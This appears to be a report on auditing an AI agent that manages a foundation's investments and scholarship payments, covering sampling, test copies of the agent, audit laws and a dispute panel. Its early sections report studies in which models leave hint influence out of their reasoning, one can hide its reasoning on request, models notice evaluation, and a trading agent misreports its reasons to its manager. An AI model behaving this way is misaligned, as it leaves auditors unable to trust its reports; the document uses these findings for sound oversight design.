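Researchers have used hints to test whether the reasoning a model writes before answering reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one answer, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

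Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was made affected its rate more than its size did. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model's final answer reveals less than its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time, though Young's keyword search may have overlooked some paraphrases.

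These percentages come from exam questions, so they are a poor guide to how often a payment agent would leave out a reason. But a dealer's marketing email resembles a planted hint. In one simulation, a trading agent also misreported the reasons for its trade to its manager.

More capable models do not necessarily give better explanations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to reasoning that is shorter and sometimes empty. In one health test, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion.

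Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI told models, for example, to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase letters when reasoning. Among reasoning texts of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This shows that Astra can hide its reasoning, but not that it usually does, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

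The reasoning is still useful as a lead. In OpenAI's tests, a second AI was substantially better at working out what a model had done when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. Actions alone were often enough to expose highly destructive behaviour, but not to distinguish subtle misconduct from an honest mistake. For the foundation, an emptied account would be obvious without any reasoning, while a slightly poor choice of bonds might not be. The auditor has something to investigate if the reasoning mentions the marketing email, but she learns little if it doesn't.

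Experts disagree about whether to store an agent's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected, and the FSB's draft suggested recording it at each decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and suppliers may forbid customers from keeping it. The foundation should probably keep it where the supplier allows, but never accept it as proof that a payment was proper.

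### How much access reviewers need

| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (transactions and messages) | Did the agent pay an invoice twice? | Who approved it, and what the agent had read |
| Logs (full decision records) | Which data and permission did the agent have? | Whether one piece of data changed its decision |
| A test copy of the agent | Would it buy the same bonds without the marketing email? | What it would do in situations nobody tests |
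| Model internals | Does the model use information that it leaves out of its reasoning? | Usually, a full explanation of the decision |

With a test copy of the agent, an auditor can use the same method as the hint experiments. The auditor could give the copy the data from the morning of the bond purchase and run it 50 times with the dealer's email and 50 times without. If it buys the low-rated bonds 41 times with the email and six times without, the email clearly influences the agent. This does not prove that the email caused the original purchase, because the agent sometimes buys the bonds without it.

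When an auditor replays an old case on a copy of the agent, the copy must have no access to real money. Vispute and Kadam describe replaying the case with recorded tool responses, so that the agent never contacts a live system. If the copy requests something the original did not, there may be no recorded response, and the auditor has to supply a realistic one.

A copy may also behave differently if it detects a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, tested Astra for OpenAI. According to the system card, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model in either direction. The foundation's auditor should therefore use real past cases where possible and avoid obviously fake names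 or amounts.

Access to internals lets reviewers examine the numbers inside the model while it runs. Boppana and colleagues, cited by Young, used such measurements to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still working it out. This requires specialists, and according to the FSB's draft, even a system's developers may not understand how it turns a particular input into an output. Logs should be enough for most of the foundation's audits, and a test copy of the agent should be enough for disputes about why it acted.

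### When an outside supplier owns the model

An investment firm can give reviewers its logs and instructions, but if it bought the model from a supplier, the supplier may withhold the model's internals and written reasoning. *CLQT* (2026), a test of AI portfolio managers, recorded how much reasoning the models produced but not the text, because suppliers generally do not return it. Specialist evaluators face similar restrictions. For example, Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

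Reed and colleagues argue that a supplier may also keep known risks secret for commercial reasons, so the regulated firm using the model never learns of them. Other risks appear only when several companies' software is combined, and perhaps none of the suppliers knows about those. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but have regulation take more account of what each supplier knew and could have prevented.

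Until the law changes, the foundation must rely on its contract with the investment firm, and the firm needs matching terms from the supplier. The contract could require exact version numbers, disclosure of known faults that affect payments, and access to the old version for, say, six months after a change. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate with a firm that manages $50 million for one client. Running an open-weight model would let the firm keep an exact copy and examine its internals, but the firm would need staff to maintain it and might have to accept a less capable model.

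If a supplier limits access, the FSB's draft suggests compensating controls such as tighter limits on use, more testing and closer human review. If these controls do not reduce the risk enough, it advises considering a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. A simple program that pays an approved list on fixed dates might be a good alternative for the foundation's scholarship payments. The agent could still read the universities' emails and propose changes to the list.

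### Privacy and trade secrets

Full records contain students' names and bank details, and perhaps an email explaining that one of them is ill. The auditor needs to search every transaction for duplicates, but she does not need all of this information. The foundation could show her the amount, date, rule checks and a code for the recipient for each of a quarter's 12,000 records. It could keep the names, emails and written reasoning encrypted until she selects a record to examine.

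Bindschaedler and colleagues' system gives each record its own key, so an auditor investigating three records can open only those three. The protection depends on how the operator handles the keys, because anyone with the key to a whole batch can open every record in it. When the foundation no longer needs a student's details, it can erase them and keep their hash. *aiAuthZ* uses this method, which leaves the chain intact and preserves proof that a decision was made.

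People affected by a decision need much less information than the auditor. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing them only the action that affected them, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. A student whose instalment stopped could receive this on one page, with no information about other students.

The investment firm has its own secrets, including its instructions to the agent and its trading plans. A competitor who knew that the agent was about to sell $3 million of shares could sell first and push the price down. The firm has good reason to delay disclosing planned trades because of this risk, but the risk is a weak reason to withhold last quarter's records. To keep the instructions confidential, the auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, read them at the firm's offices and take away only her notes.

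If the firm still refuses to open a record, or has lost it, an "undecided" finding would let the firm benefit from the missing evidence. The contract could instead require the firm to either prove that the transaction was proper or repay any loss.

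## Carrying out a periodic audit

### Scope and criteria

Before the auditor opens any records, she and the trustees should agree in writing on what she will examine and what will count as a fault. The foundation's audit might cover every transaction made by every copy of the agent from January to March, along with the gateway's limits and the finance director's approvals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models, warns against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from tests of one component. An auditor who tested only the agent's language model could miss a gateway that had stopped checking payments.

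The criteria should be precise enough for two auditors to reach the same answer. "Invests prudently" fails this test, while "keeps shares between 55% and 65% of the fund" passes it. When the trustees cannot write such a criterion, as with the low-rated bonds, the auditor can report the facts and leave the judgement to the review panel.

| What she assesses | A question she might ask | Main evidence |
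|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the mandate | Did the agent ever push shares outside 55–65% of the fund? | Custodian's daily holdings |
| Conflicts of interest | Did it favour companies related to the investment firm? | List of related companies; rival prices |
| Quality of execution | Did it trade close to the market price? | Independent price data |
| Unauthorised actions | Did each action have a valid permission and any approval it needed? | Gateway and approval system |
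| Security | Who can change the agent or its limits, and can an outsider mislead it? | Access lists; tests with forged emails |
| Accuracy of reports to the asset owner | Do the reported returns, fees and holdings match the real ones? | Auditor's own calculation from the custodian's data |

To judge execution, the auditor compares the price of each trade with the market price when the agent decided to make it. She needs to look at the differences across all the trades together. Suppose the agent trades $49.5 million in a quarter at prices that are, on average, 0.05% worse than they should be. No single trade would look wrong, but the foundation would lose about $25,000.

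Checking the reports against the custodian's data is worth stating explicitly, because even large audit firms sometimes rely on a client's own figures. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, describes one such case in *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Deloitte tested a client's customer discounts using the client's own report, without checking that the report was accurate.

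### Assessing risks and testing controls

The auditor then decides where to spend her time. For each risk she can ask how much it might cost, how likely it is and what has changed since the last audit. If the agent gained a new tool for reading invoices in February, that tool deserves more attention than currency conversions that have worked for two years.

She should choose some of what she reviews at random, because her idea of what is risky may be wrong and the investment firm may be able to guess it. Of the 64 Deloitte audits in its 2025 inspection, the PCAOB chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A team that looks at emerging topics chose the other four.

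Next she tests the controls by trying to get past them. She could use a test account to submit a payment of $10,001, a payment to an unlisted account, a second instalment for the same student and a payment whose approval expired yesterday. The gateway should reject all four. A program applies a rule the same way each time, so one test per rule is usually enough if she also confirms that nobody changed the gateway during the quarter. People are less consistent, so she needs to check a sample of the finance director's approvals, comparing the amount and recipient on each with the order that went to the bank.

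The auditor runs these tests before sampling transactions because the results affect how large the sample should be. If the gateway reliably blocks payments to unlisted accounts, the auditor can spend fewer hours looking for them. In another of the Deloitte audits, the firm tested too few revenue items because it relied on client controls that it had not fully tested.

### How many actions to check

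A computer search of the quarter's 12,000 transactions can find faults that are easy to define, such as a run of payments just below the $2,000 approval threshold. The auditor needs to review a sample to find faults that take human judgement, such as an invoice for work that nobody ordered.

If a proportion *p* of the actions is faulty and she checks *n* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one fault is:

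1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one action is sound, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* sampled actions are. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total and that the auditor recognises every fault she sees.

| Share of actions that are faulty | 60 checked | 200 checked | 299 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 87% | 95% |
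| 0.1% | 6% | 18% | 26% |

An auditor can find common faults by reading a small sample of records, but finding rare ones takes a much larger sample. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one action in a thousand, the auditor would have to read more than 2,600 of the 12,000 records, which would take her about 1,300 hours.

By the same formula, if she checks *n* actions and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident only that the faulty share is below about 3/*n*. After 200 clean checks the limit is 1.5%, so there could still be up to 180 faulty transactions in the quarter. If she recognises only 70% of the faults she looks at, that number rises to about 260. If she does find a fault among the 200, she should correct it, work out what caused it, and search the full record for others with the same cause.

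A random sample is also as likely to include a $300 instalment as a $240,000 trade. If one $240,000 trade among 12,000 transactions is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 2.5% chance of including it. Auditors deal with this by sampling dollars instead of transactions.

Suppose the quarter's transactions total $50 million, and the trustees can tolerate up to $500,000 in faulty transactions going undetected. That is 1% of the total, so by the formula the auditor needs to select about 300 dollars for a 95% chance of hitting a faulty one. She lists the transactions with a running total, starts at a random dollar, then selects every 166,667th dollar and examines the transaction containing it. Her sample is certain to include any trade above $166,667, while a $300 instalment has about one chance in 556 of being included.

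One sample of this kind would be a mistake for the foundation. Payments make up only about $500,000 of the $50 million, so about three of the 300 picks would be payments. Yet the foundation may lose all of a wrong payment, while reversing a wrong trade might cost 1% of its value.

It would be better to sample payments and trades separately and set the tolerance for each by the likely loss. If the trustees can accept missing a $25,000 loss in each, they can tolerate $25,000 of wrong payments and $2.5 million of wrong trades. Each tolerance is about 5% of the total value of those payments or trades, so each sample needs about 60 picks.

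The auditor would then read 60 payments and 60 trades. If she reads 200 records a quarter, she has 80 left for transactions that look suspicious, such as first payments to new accounts. She may find the most faults in these 80, but she cannot use them to estimate the fault rate in the rest because she did not choose them at random.

Sampling by value cannot detect a payment that the agent failed to make, because a missing payment adds no dollars to the total. To find missing payments, the auditor should start from the list of students and look for each student's instalment.

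### Testing a copy of the agent

The records cover only situations that have already happened. On a test copy, the auditor can see what the agent does when share prices fall 8% in a day, when the holdings data stops updating, or when a regular supplier's invoice arrives with new bank details. She should run each test with the gateway in place to check the whole arrangement, then again without it to see what the agent would try to do if the gateway failed.

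The agent may behave differently from one run to the next, so the sampling formula applies here too. If the agent refuses a forged invoice 20 times out of 20, it might still pay as many as 14% of such invoices. If it refuses 300 times out of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1%. At an assumed 20 cents a run, 300 runs of each of ten situations would cost $600, and a program can count how often the agent asked to make the payment.

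The auditor should write the test situations herself and keep them secret from the investment firm, which could otherwise adjust the agent to pass. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company under audit from watching or influencing the tests. She also has to confirm that the copy uses the same model version, instructions and tools as the live agent, or she will be testing a different agent.

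### Grading and reporting the findings

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A hard limit or the stop control does not work | The gateway allowed a $40 payment to an unlisted account | Same day |
| Serious | The agent broke the mandate, or a report misled the trustees | The March report overstated the fund's return | Two weeks |
| Moderate | An isolated error caused a small loss | The agent paid a $900 invoice twice | One month |
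| Minor | A record is incomplete, with no loss | Ten decision records lack a version number | Next audit |

The $40 payment gets a higher grade than the $900 one because the next payment to an unlisted account could be $10,000. Grades should reflect both what a fault has cost so far and what it could lead to. For the same reason, a loss is not always a finding. If the agent bought suitable bonds at a fair price and they later lost value, the auditor has nothing to report.

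The auditor should report what she examined, what she found and what she did not test. For example, she might conclude, "We checked 60 payments chosen by value and found no faults. We are 95% confident that faulty payments totalled less than $25,000." The trustees learn far more from this than from a statement that the agent is safe. The investment firm should have perhaps ten days to correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor decides the conclusions.

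At the next audit she should test each repair herself, since the investment firm may believe it has fixed a fault that is still there. Publishing some findings can also help. The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months. The foundation could publish a yearly summary that leaves out minor findings the investment firm has fixed.

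### How often to audit

A fault that starts at a random time runs for half the audit period, on average, before the period ends, which is 26 weeks with a yearly audit and six and a half with a quarterly one. Reading a sample of 200 records costs $15,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, so moving from yearly to quarterly samples adds $45,000 a year. The extra samples are worth their cost if they catch one fault a year that loses more than about $2,300 a week, roughly the loss from paying 33 students who have left university.

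Quarterly samples make sense while the agent is new. After a year without serious findings, the foundation could move to two samples a year. It could test the controls and the copy once a year, which might take 60 hours and cost $9,000. The auditor should also choose one date herself without giving notice, because the investment firm can prepare for audits on a fixed schedule.

Some events should trigger an audit outside the regular schedule. These include incidents, such as a large unexplained loss or an emergency stop, and new permissions, such as access to another bank account. A new model version should also trigger an audit, since the agent may handle the same invoice differently after the change.

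Brundage and colleagues suggest setting the frequency of audits by how quickly the thing being audited changes. They would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that changes from day to day. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be for a finding to lapse.

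If the supplier updates its model every month, reading 200 records each time would cost the foundation $180,000 a year. Repeating the $600 set of tests on each new version before it handles any money would be cheaper. If the old version never paid a forged invoice in 300 runs and the new one paid it in nine, the investment firm should keep the old version until it knows why.

In continuous auditing, the auditor's own program receives a copy of every transaction from the custodian and the gateway and compares it with the criteria, usually within a day. The program passes anything suspicious to a person. It could detect a duplicate invoice the next morning instead of three months later.

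Most of the running cost comes from false alarms. Suppose four of the month's 4,000 transactions are faulty, and the program flags three of them along with 1% of the sound ones. The auditor then has 43 alerts to check, 40 of them false. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 11 hours a month and costs roughly $19,000 a year. Setting up the program might take another 200 hours, or $30,000.

That compares well with $60,000 a year for quarterly samples, but the program cannot verify that an invoice is for real work, so the foundation would still need some sampling. The program should only raise alerts, because if it could block payments, it would become one of the controls the auditor is supposed to test.

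### How good audits are

The PCAOB's inspections provide some of the best evidence on the quality of professional audits. The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest US firms.

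| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller clients may get worse audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits it inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that the 2025 inspection covered 103 audits by 61 audit firms.

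An audit can be deficient even if the accounts were correct. The PCAOB found three deficient audits at Deloitte in 2025, and none led to a restatement or a withdrawn opinion. Inspectors also mostly choose audits they expect to be difficult, so the rates are not estimates for all audits. None of the 12 Deloitte audits that the PCAOB chose at random was deficient, but with such a small sample, the true rate could still be as high as 22% by the formula above.

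The sharp fall at the Big Four is hard to interpret. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the earlier trend would have reduced the combined rate to between 14% and 17%, and that the chance of a fall this large by luck was about one in 14,000.

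Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and unlike the year before, the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. He admits this is speculation, because the law keeps the discussions between inspectors and firms secret. His doubts are reasonable, but they do not prove that the audits were bad. Outsiders see only the final report, so it is hard for them to tell better work from weaker inspection.

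Kramer suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft inspection report and the published one. The foundation can similarly have its auditor send the trustees both the draft and the final version of her own report. Repeat checks by a second firm, as in the Gujarat experiment, would also help.

### Levels of assurance

Trustees can misjudge an audit if they do not know how thorough it was. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which requires more evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop AI. They also estimate costs, but these estimates are very uncertain.

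| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to several systems | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas outside the sample |
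| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible or very difficult. AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it.

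The foundation could not afford any of these. AAL-1 alone would cost 15–30% of the $2 million it pays out each year. But it can use the main distinction between the first two levels, which is whether the auditor relies on the company's statements or on evidence she gathers herself. An auditor who reads the investment firm's policies and interviews its staff provides something like the first level. If she takes data directly from the custodian, tests the gateway and runs a copy of the agent, her work is closer to the second, though on a much smaller scale. She should state in her report which kind of audit she did.

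### When the law requires an audit of the developer

An audit of the foundation's agent covers one model, with particular instructions, tools and limits, and one client's money. It is separate from an audit of the model's developer, which covers how the developer tests its models, protects them from theft and decides when to release them. New US state laws deal mainly with audits of developers, so trustees cannot assume that such a law has put anyone in charge of checking their agent.

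On 6 July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the law and its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

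The auditor must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to prove that their processes work.

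These risks are far larger than the foundation's. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an agent lost the foundation's entire $50 million, the damage would be 5% of the $1 billion threshold. A developer could therefore pass its audit with a model that often pays forged invoices. It could also fail because it protected its models poorly against theft, even if the foundation's agent was working well.

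The published reports may still be useful. If one describes a weakness in how the model responds to misleading instructions, the foundation's auditor can add a test for it. She could not find some of these weaknesses herself, because she cannot see how the supplier trained or tested the model.

California has taken a voluntary approach to AI audits. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert AI auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

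A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The version CalMatters published before the bill was signed would ban unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 2029. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the law might apply beyond developers. A charity's duty to review its investment manager comes from state law, so a California foundation should ask a lawyer whether the auditor of its agent must register.

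## Hearing a case and making the ruling binding

The review panel needs a procedure for answering questions about the mandate that an auditor leaves to it. The trustees and the investment firm should agree on that procedure before the first dispute, because once a dispute begins, each side will prefer the rules that help it win.

### A dispute over housing bonds

Suppose that over eight weeks the agent sells $4 million of government bonds and buys bonds issued by eight small housing associations, $500,000 from each. The new bonds are on the approved list and pay $48,000 a year more in interest than the old ones. Bonds stay at 35% of the fund. The agent buys in orders of $20,000, below the $25,000 threshold for the finance director's consent.

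The agent has kept within every limit, but 8% of the fund is now in illiquid bonds, which are hard to sell quickly at a fair price. In some weeks nobody trades them. Dealers would buy the whole holding today at 6% below its recorded value, a loss of $240,000. Selling it gradually over nine months might cost only 1%, or $40,000.

The trustees think the bonds tie up too much money for a fund that is supposed to preserve its capital. The investment firm replies that the mandate permits the bonds and that the foundation can pay its scholarships from cash. Both positions are reasonable.

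### Who can open a case

The trustees, the finance director, the auditor and the investment firm should all be able to bring a case. The firm might want a ruling before it lets the agent try something new. Students should be able to bring cases only about decisions on their own payments, and they should complain to the finance director first. The panel is too expensive for small claims, so it should decline them unless they raise a question about what the mandate means.

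Some events should open a case automatically, so that nobody has to accuse the investment firm first. These could include a critical audit finding, an emergency use of the stop control, the firm's refusal to hand over a record, or a report from the custodian that more than 5% of the fund has gone 20 trading days without a market price.

The price rule did open the case here, but it did so late. The agent's own trades supplied fresh prices while it was buying, so the 20 days began only when it stopped. The rule would have worked better if it had ignored those trades.

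| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The custodian's report opens the case |
| 1 | One panel member issues an interim order |
| 5 | The investment firm hands over its records |
| 15 | The firm sends its written answer |
| 25 | The panel hears both sides |
| 42 | The panel issues its ruling, with reasons |
| 56 | Last day to appeal |

### Interim orders

An interim order stops the agent from making the dispute worse during the 42 days before the ruling. One panel member should be able to issue the order alone, but it should lapse after ten days unless a majority of the panel confirms it.

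The order should cover as little as possible. In this case, it bars the agent from buying more housing bonds and requires the finance director's consent to sell any. If the panel suspended the whole agent instead, the foundation's staff would have to process about 750 scholarship instalments and 150 invoices by hand.

English courts decide whether to grant such orders using the test from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975). The judge asks whether there is a serious question to decide, whether money could later make up for the harm, and which side would suffer more from a wrong interim decision. The panel can roughly estimate the last part in dollars. Suppose the agent would otherwise buy another $1 million of the bonds. Waiting six weeks costs the fund about $1,400 in extra interest, while buying the bonds and then having to sell them costs at least $10,000. The interim order is therefore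 worthwhile if the trustees have at least a one-in-seven chance of winning.

### Evidence and the firm's answer

The panel needs the decision records, the custodian's data and price quotes from dealers who did not sell the agent the bonds. Each side should see whatever the panel relies on, with students' names and the firm's future trading plans removed. If a record is missing, the firm should have to justify the transaction, as in an audit.

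In this case, the records show that the agent ranked bonds by interest and credit rating and had no data on how often they traded. The auditor runs a test copy of the agent 50 times with the original data, and it buys housing bonds in 43 runs. When she adds the dealers' quotes, it buys them in four. The agent probably lacked the information rather than ignored it, and this difference will matter when the firm has to prevent a repeat.

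A named employee, not the agent, should write the firm's answer and sign it.

The firm's best point is that the foundation may never need to sell the housing bonds in a hurry, because it spends $2 million a year and holds $2.5 million in cash and about $30 million in shares it can sell within days. The trustees answer that the bonds' recorded value could be as much as $240,000 too high, and that the firm's monthly reports listed them only as "bonds". If share prices fell sharply, the agent would also have to sell bonds to buy shares, and nearly a quarter of its bonds would be hard to sell.

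### The ruling, the appeal and publication

The panel should decide whether the firm broke the mandate before it decides on a remedy. Suppose it finds that the purchases fit the mandate's wording but that a holding this large conflicts with its purpose of preserving capital. It orders the firm to cut the holding to 2% of the fund, or $1 million, within nine months. The firm must return to the panel before accepting a price more than 1% below an independent valuation. Selling $3 million of the bonds immediately would cost about $180,000, so a stricter deadline would harm the people the ruling is supposed to protect.

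The panel awards no compensation, because the firm's reading of the mandate was reasonable. If the agent had kept buying bonds after the interim order, the firm would have had to pay for any loss on them.

The panel's reasons matter as much as its order. If the panel writes only "reduce the housing bonds", the agent might put the money into equally illiquid hospital bonds next month. If the panel explains that the housing bonds would take too long to sell, the firm can apply the ruling to other assets. A member who disagrees should write a short dissent, which will help the trustees if they later rewrite the clause.

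Panels sometimes miss their deadlines. If the interim order then lapses automatically, the firm has a reason to delay, and if it continues indefinitely, the trustees have one. A reasonable compromise is one extension of two weeks, after which the substitute members take over.

An appeal should go to someone who did not sit on the panel, such as a retired judge, and be limited to serious faults. Examples are a hidden conflict of interest, a refusal to hear one side, an order beyond the panel's powers or an obvious calculation error. The ban on further purchases should continue during the appeal, because the agent can buy the bonds later. The forced sale should wait until the appeal is decided, because the firm may be unable to buy the same bonds back.

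The foundation should publish the ruling, but in this case only after the sale. If dealers learn that it must sell $3 million of thinly traded bonds by a fixed date, they will offer less for them.

### Law, technical control and internal policy

The investment firm may dislike the ruling and do nothing. The foundation therefore has to decide in advance what would make the firm obey.

The usual way to make a panel's rulings binding is a contract in which the firm agrees to carry them out. If the contract sets up a proper arbitration, a court can enforce the decision much as it would a judgment, and the New York Convention of 1958 extends this to more than 170 countries. If the contract makes the panel members experts rather than arbitrators, the foundation may have to sue the firm for breach of contract. Both routes take time. If enforcement takes a year, the agent will make another 48,000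 transactions, and the firm may go bankrupt before it pays.

The contract can put more pressure on the firm to obey a ruling by letting the foundation leave without a penalty if it doesn't. Assuming a fee of 0.5% of the fund, the firm earns $250,000 a year from the foundation. To keep that income, the firm would probably accept an order that costs it $20,000, but perhaps not one that costs $2 million.

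If the fund is a trust, the trust deed (the document that creates it) should give the panel its powers. The deed also binds trustees who join later. A promise from the current trustees to obey the panel may be worthless, because trustees generally cannot agree in advance to let someone else make their decisions.

Regulation can bind a firm that would never have agreed to a panel, as Canada's rule on review committees does for some conflicts of interest. But a regulator has authority over only some firms and decisions, and it may take months to notice that a firm has disobeyed.

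Technical control lets the panel enforce a ruling without the firm's cooperation. The foundation could instruct its custodian to reject any purchase of housing bonds once two of the three panel members sign a block. On a blockchain, the members could hold keys that cancel a transaction during its timelock. The block takes effect in seconds and works even if the firm is bankrupt.

A veto can prevent a purchase, but it cannot make anyone sell $3 million of bonds patiently at a fair price. Giving the panel power to trade would allow the sale but create a worse problem, because the panel would then be managing the money itself when it is supposed to judge how the money is managed. A better contract would let the trustees appoint another manager to make the sale if the first one refuses. Technical control also fails if the agent has a second account that the panel cannot block, or if a panel member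 loses a key.

Internal policy is the weakest of these methods. The firm adopts a rule that its staff will follow the panel's decisions. This costs little and needs no negotiation, but the firm can change the rule when a ruling becomes expensive. If it advertised the rule to clients and then broke it, a regulator might treat that as misleading them, but the regulator's response would not get the bonds sold.

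The foundation should use the custodian's block for interim orders and bans on purchases, and the contract for everything that requires the firm to act.

### How often operators obey

Real panels differ widely in what they can order. None of the three below was set up to oversee an AI agent, but each has had to deal with an organisation that might not want to obey it.

| Panel | What it can order | What it leaves to others |
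|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Removal or restoration of a particular post | Changes to Meta's rules |
| Norway's Council on Ethics | Nothing | Every decision to sell a company's shares |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | Immediate changes to a blockchain's core programs | Release of the funds it has frozen |

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. As Dawn explains, its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its recommendations on the wider rules do not. Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years* summarises a five-year impact report, which says Meta has carried out the case rulings. Because restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, this record is weak evidence that an investment firm would obey an order costing it $200,000.

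The figures for recommendations are harder to interpret. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports implementation or progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, but "progress" includes work that Meta has not finished. The Board asks Meta for proof that it has implemented a change, which is better than accepting the company's word. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

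The appendix to that report lists 89 recommendations by their current status. Meta classed 21 (24%) as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on two. The 24% is not the completion rate for all 326 recommendations, because Meta had dealt with many of the others in earlier years. Reports on how often a panel's recommendations are followed should give separate figures for finished work, unfinished work and refusals.

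In 2023, the Board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as the binding ruling required, but declined to follow the recommendation, which was not binding. In the same way, if the foundation's panel could bind the firm only on individual purchases, the firm could sell the housing bonds and still let the agent buy something similar.

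The Board's powers may be widening. Turner writes that it has agreed to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, manages the country's oil fund. The Council on Ethics only ever had the power to advise the bank on which companies to exclude or put under observation. The bank usually followed the advice but could choose a milder measure. In 2017, for example, the Council recommended formal observation of the oil company Eni, but the bank decided to discuss corruption risks with the company instead.

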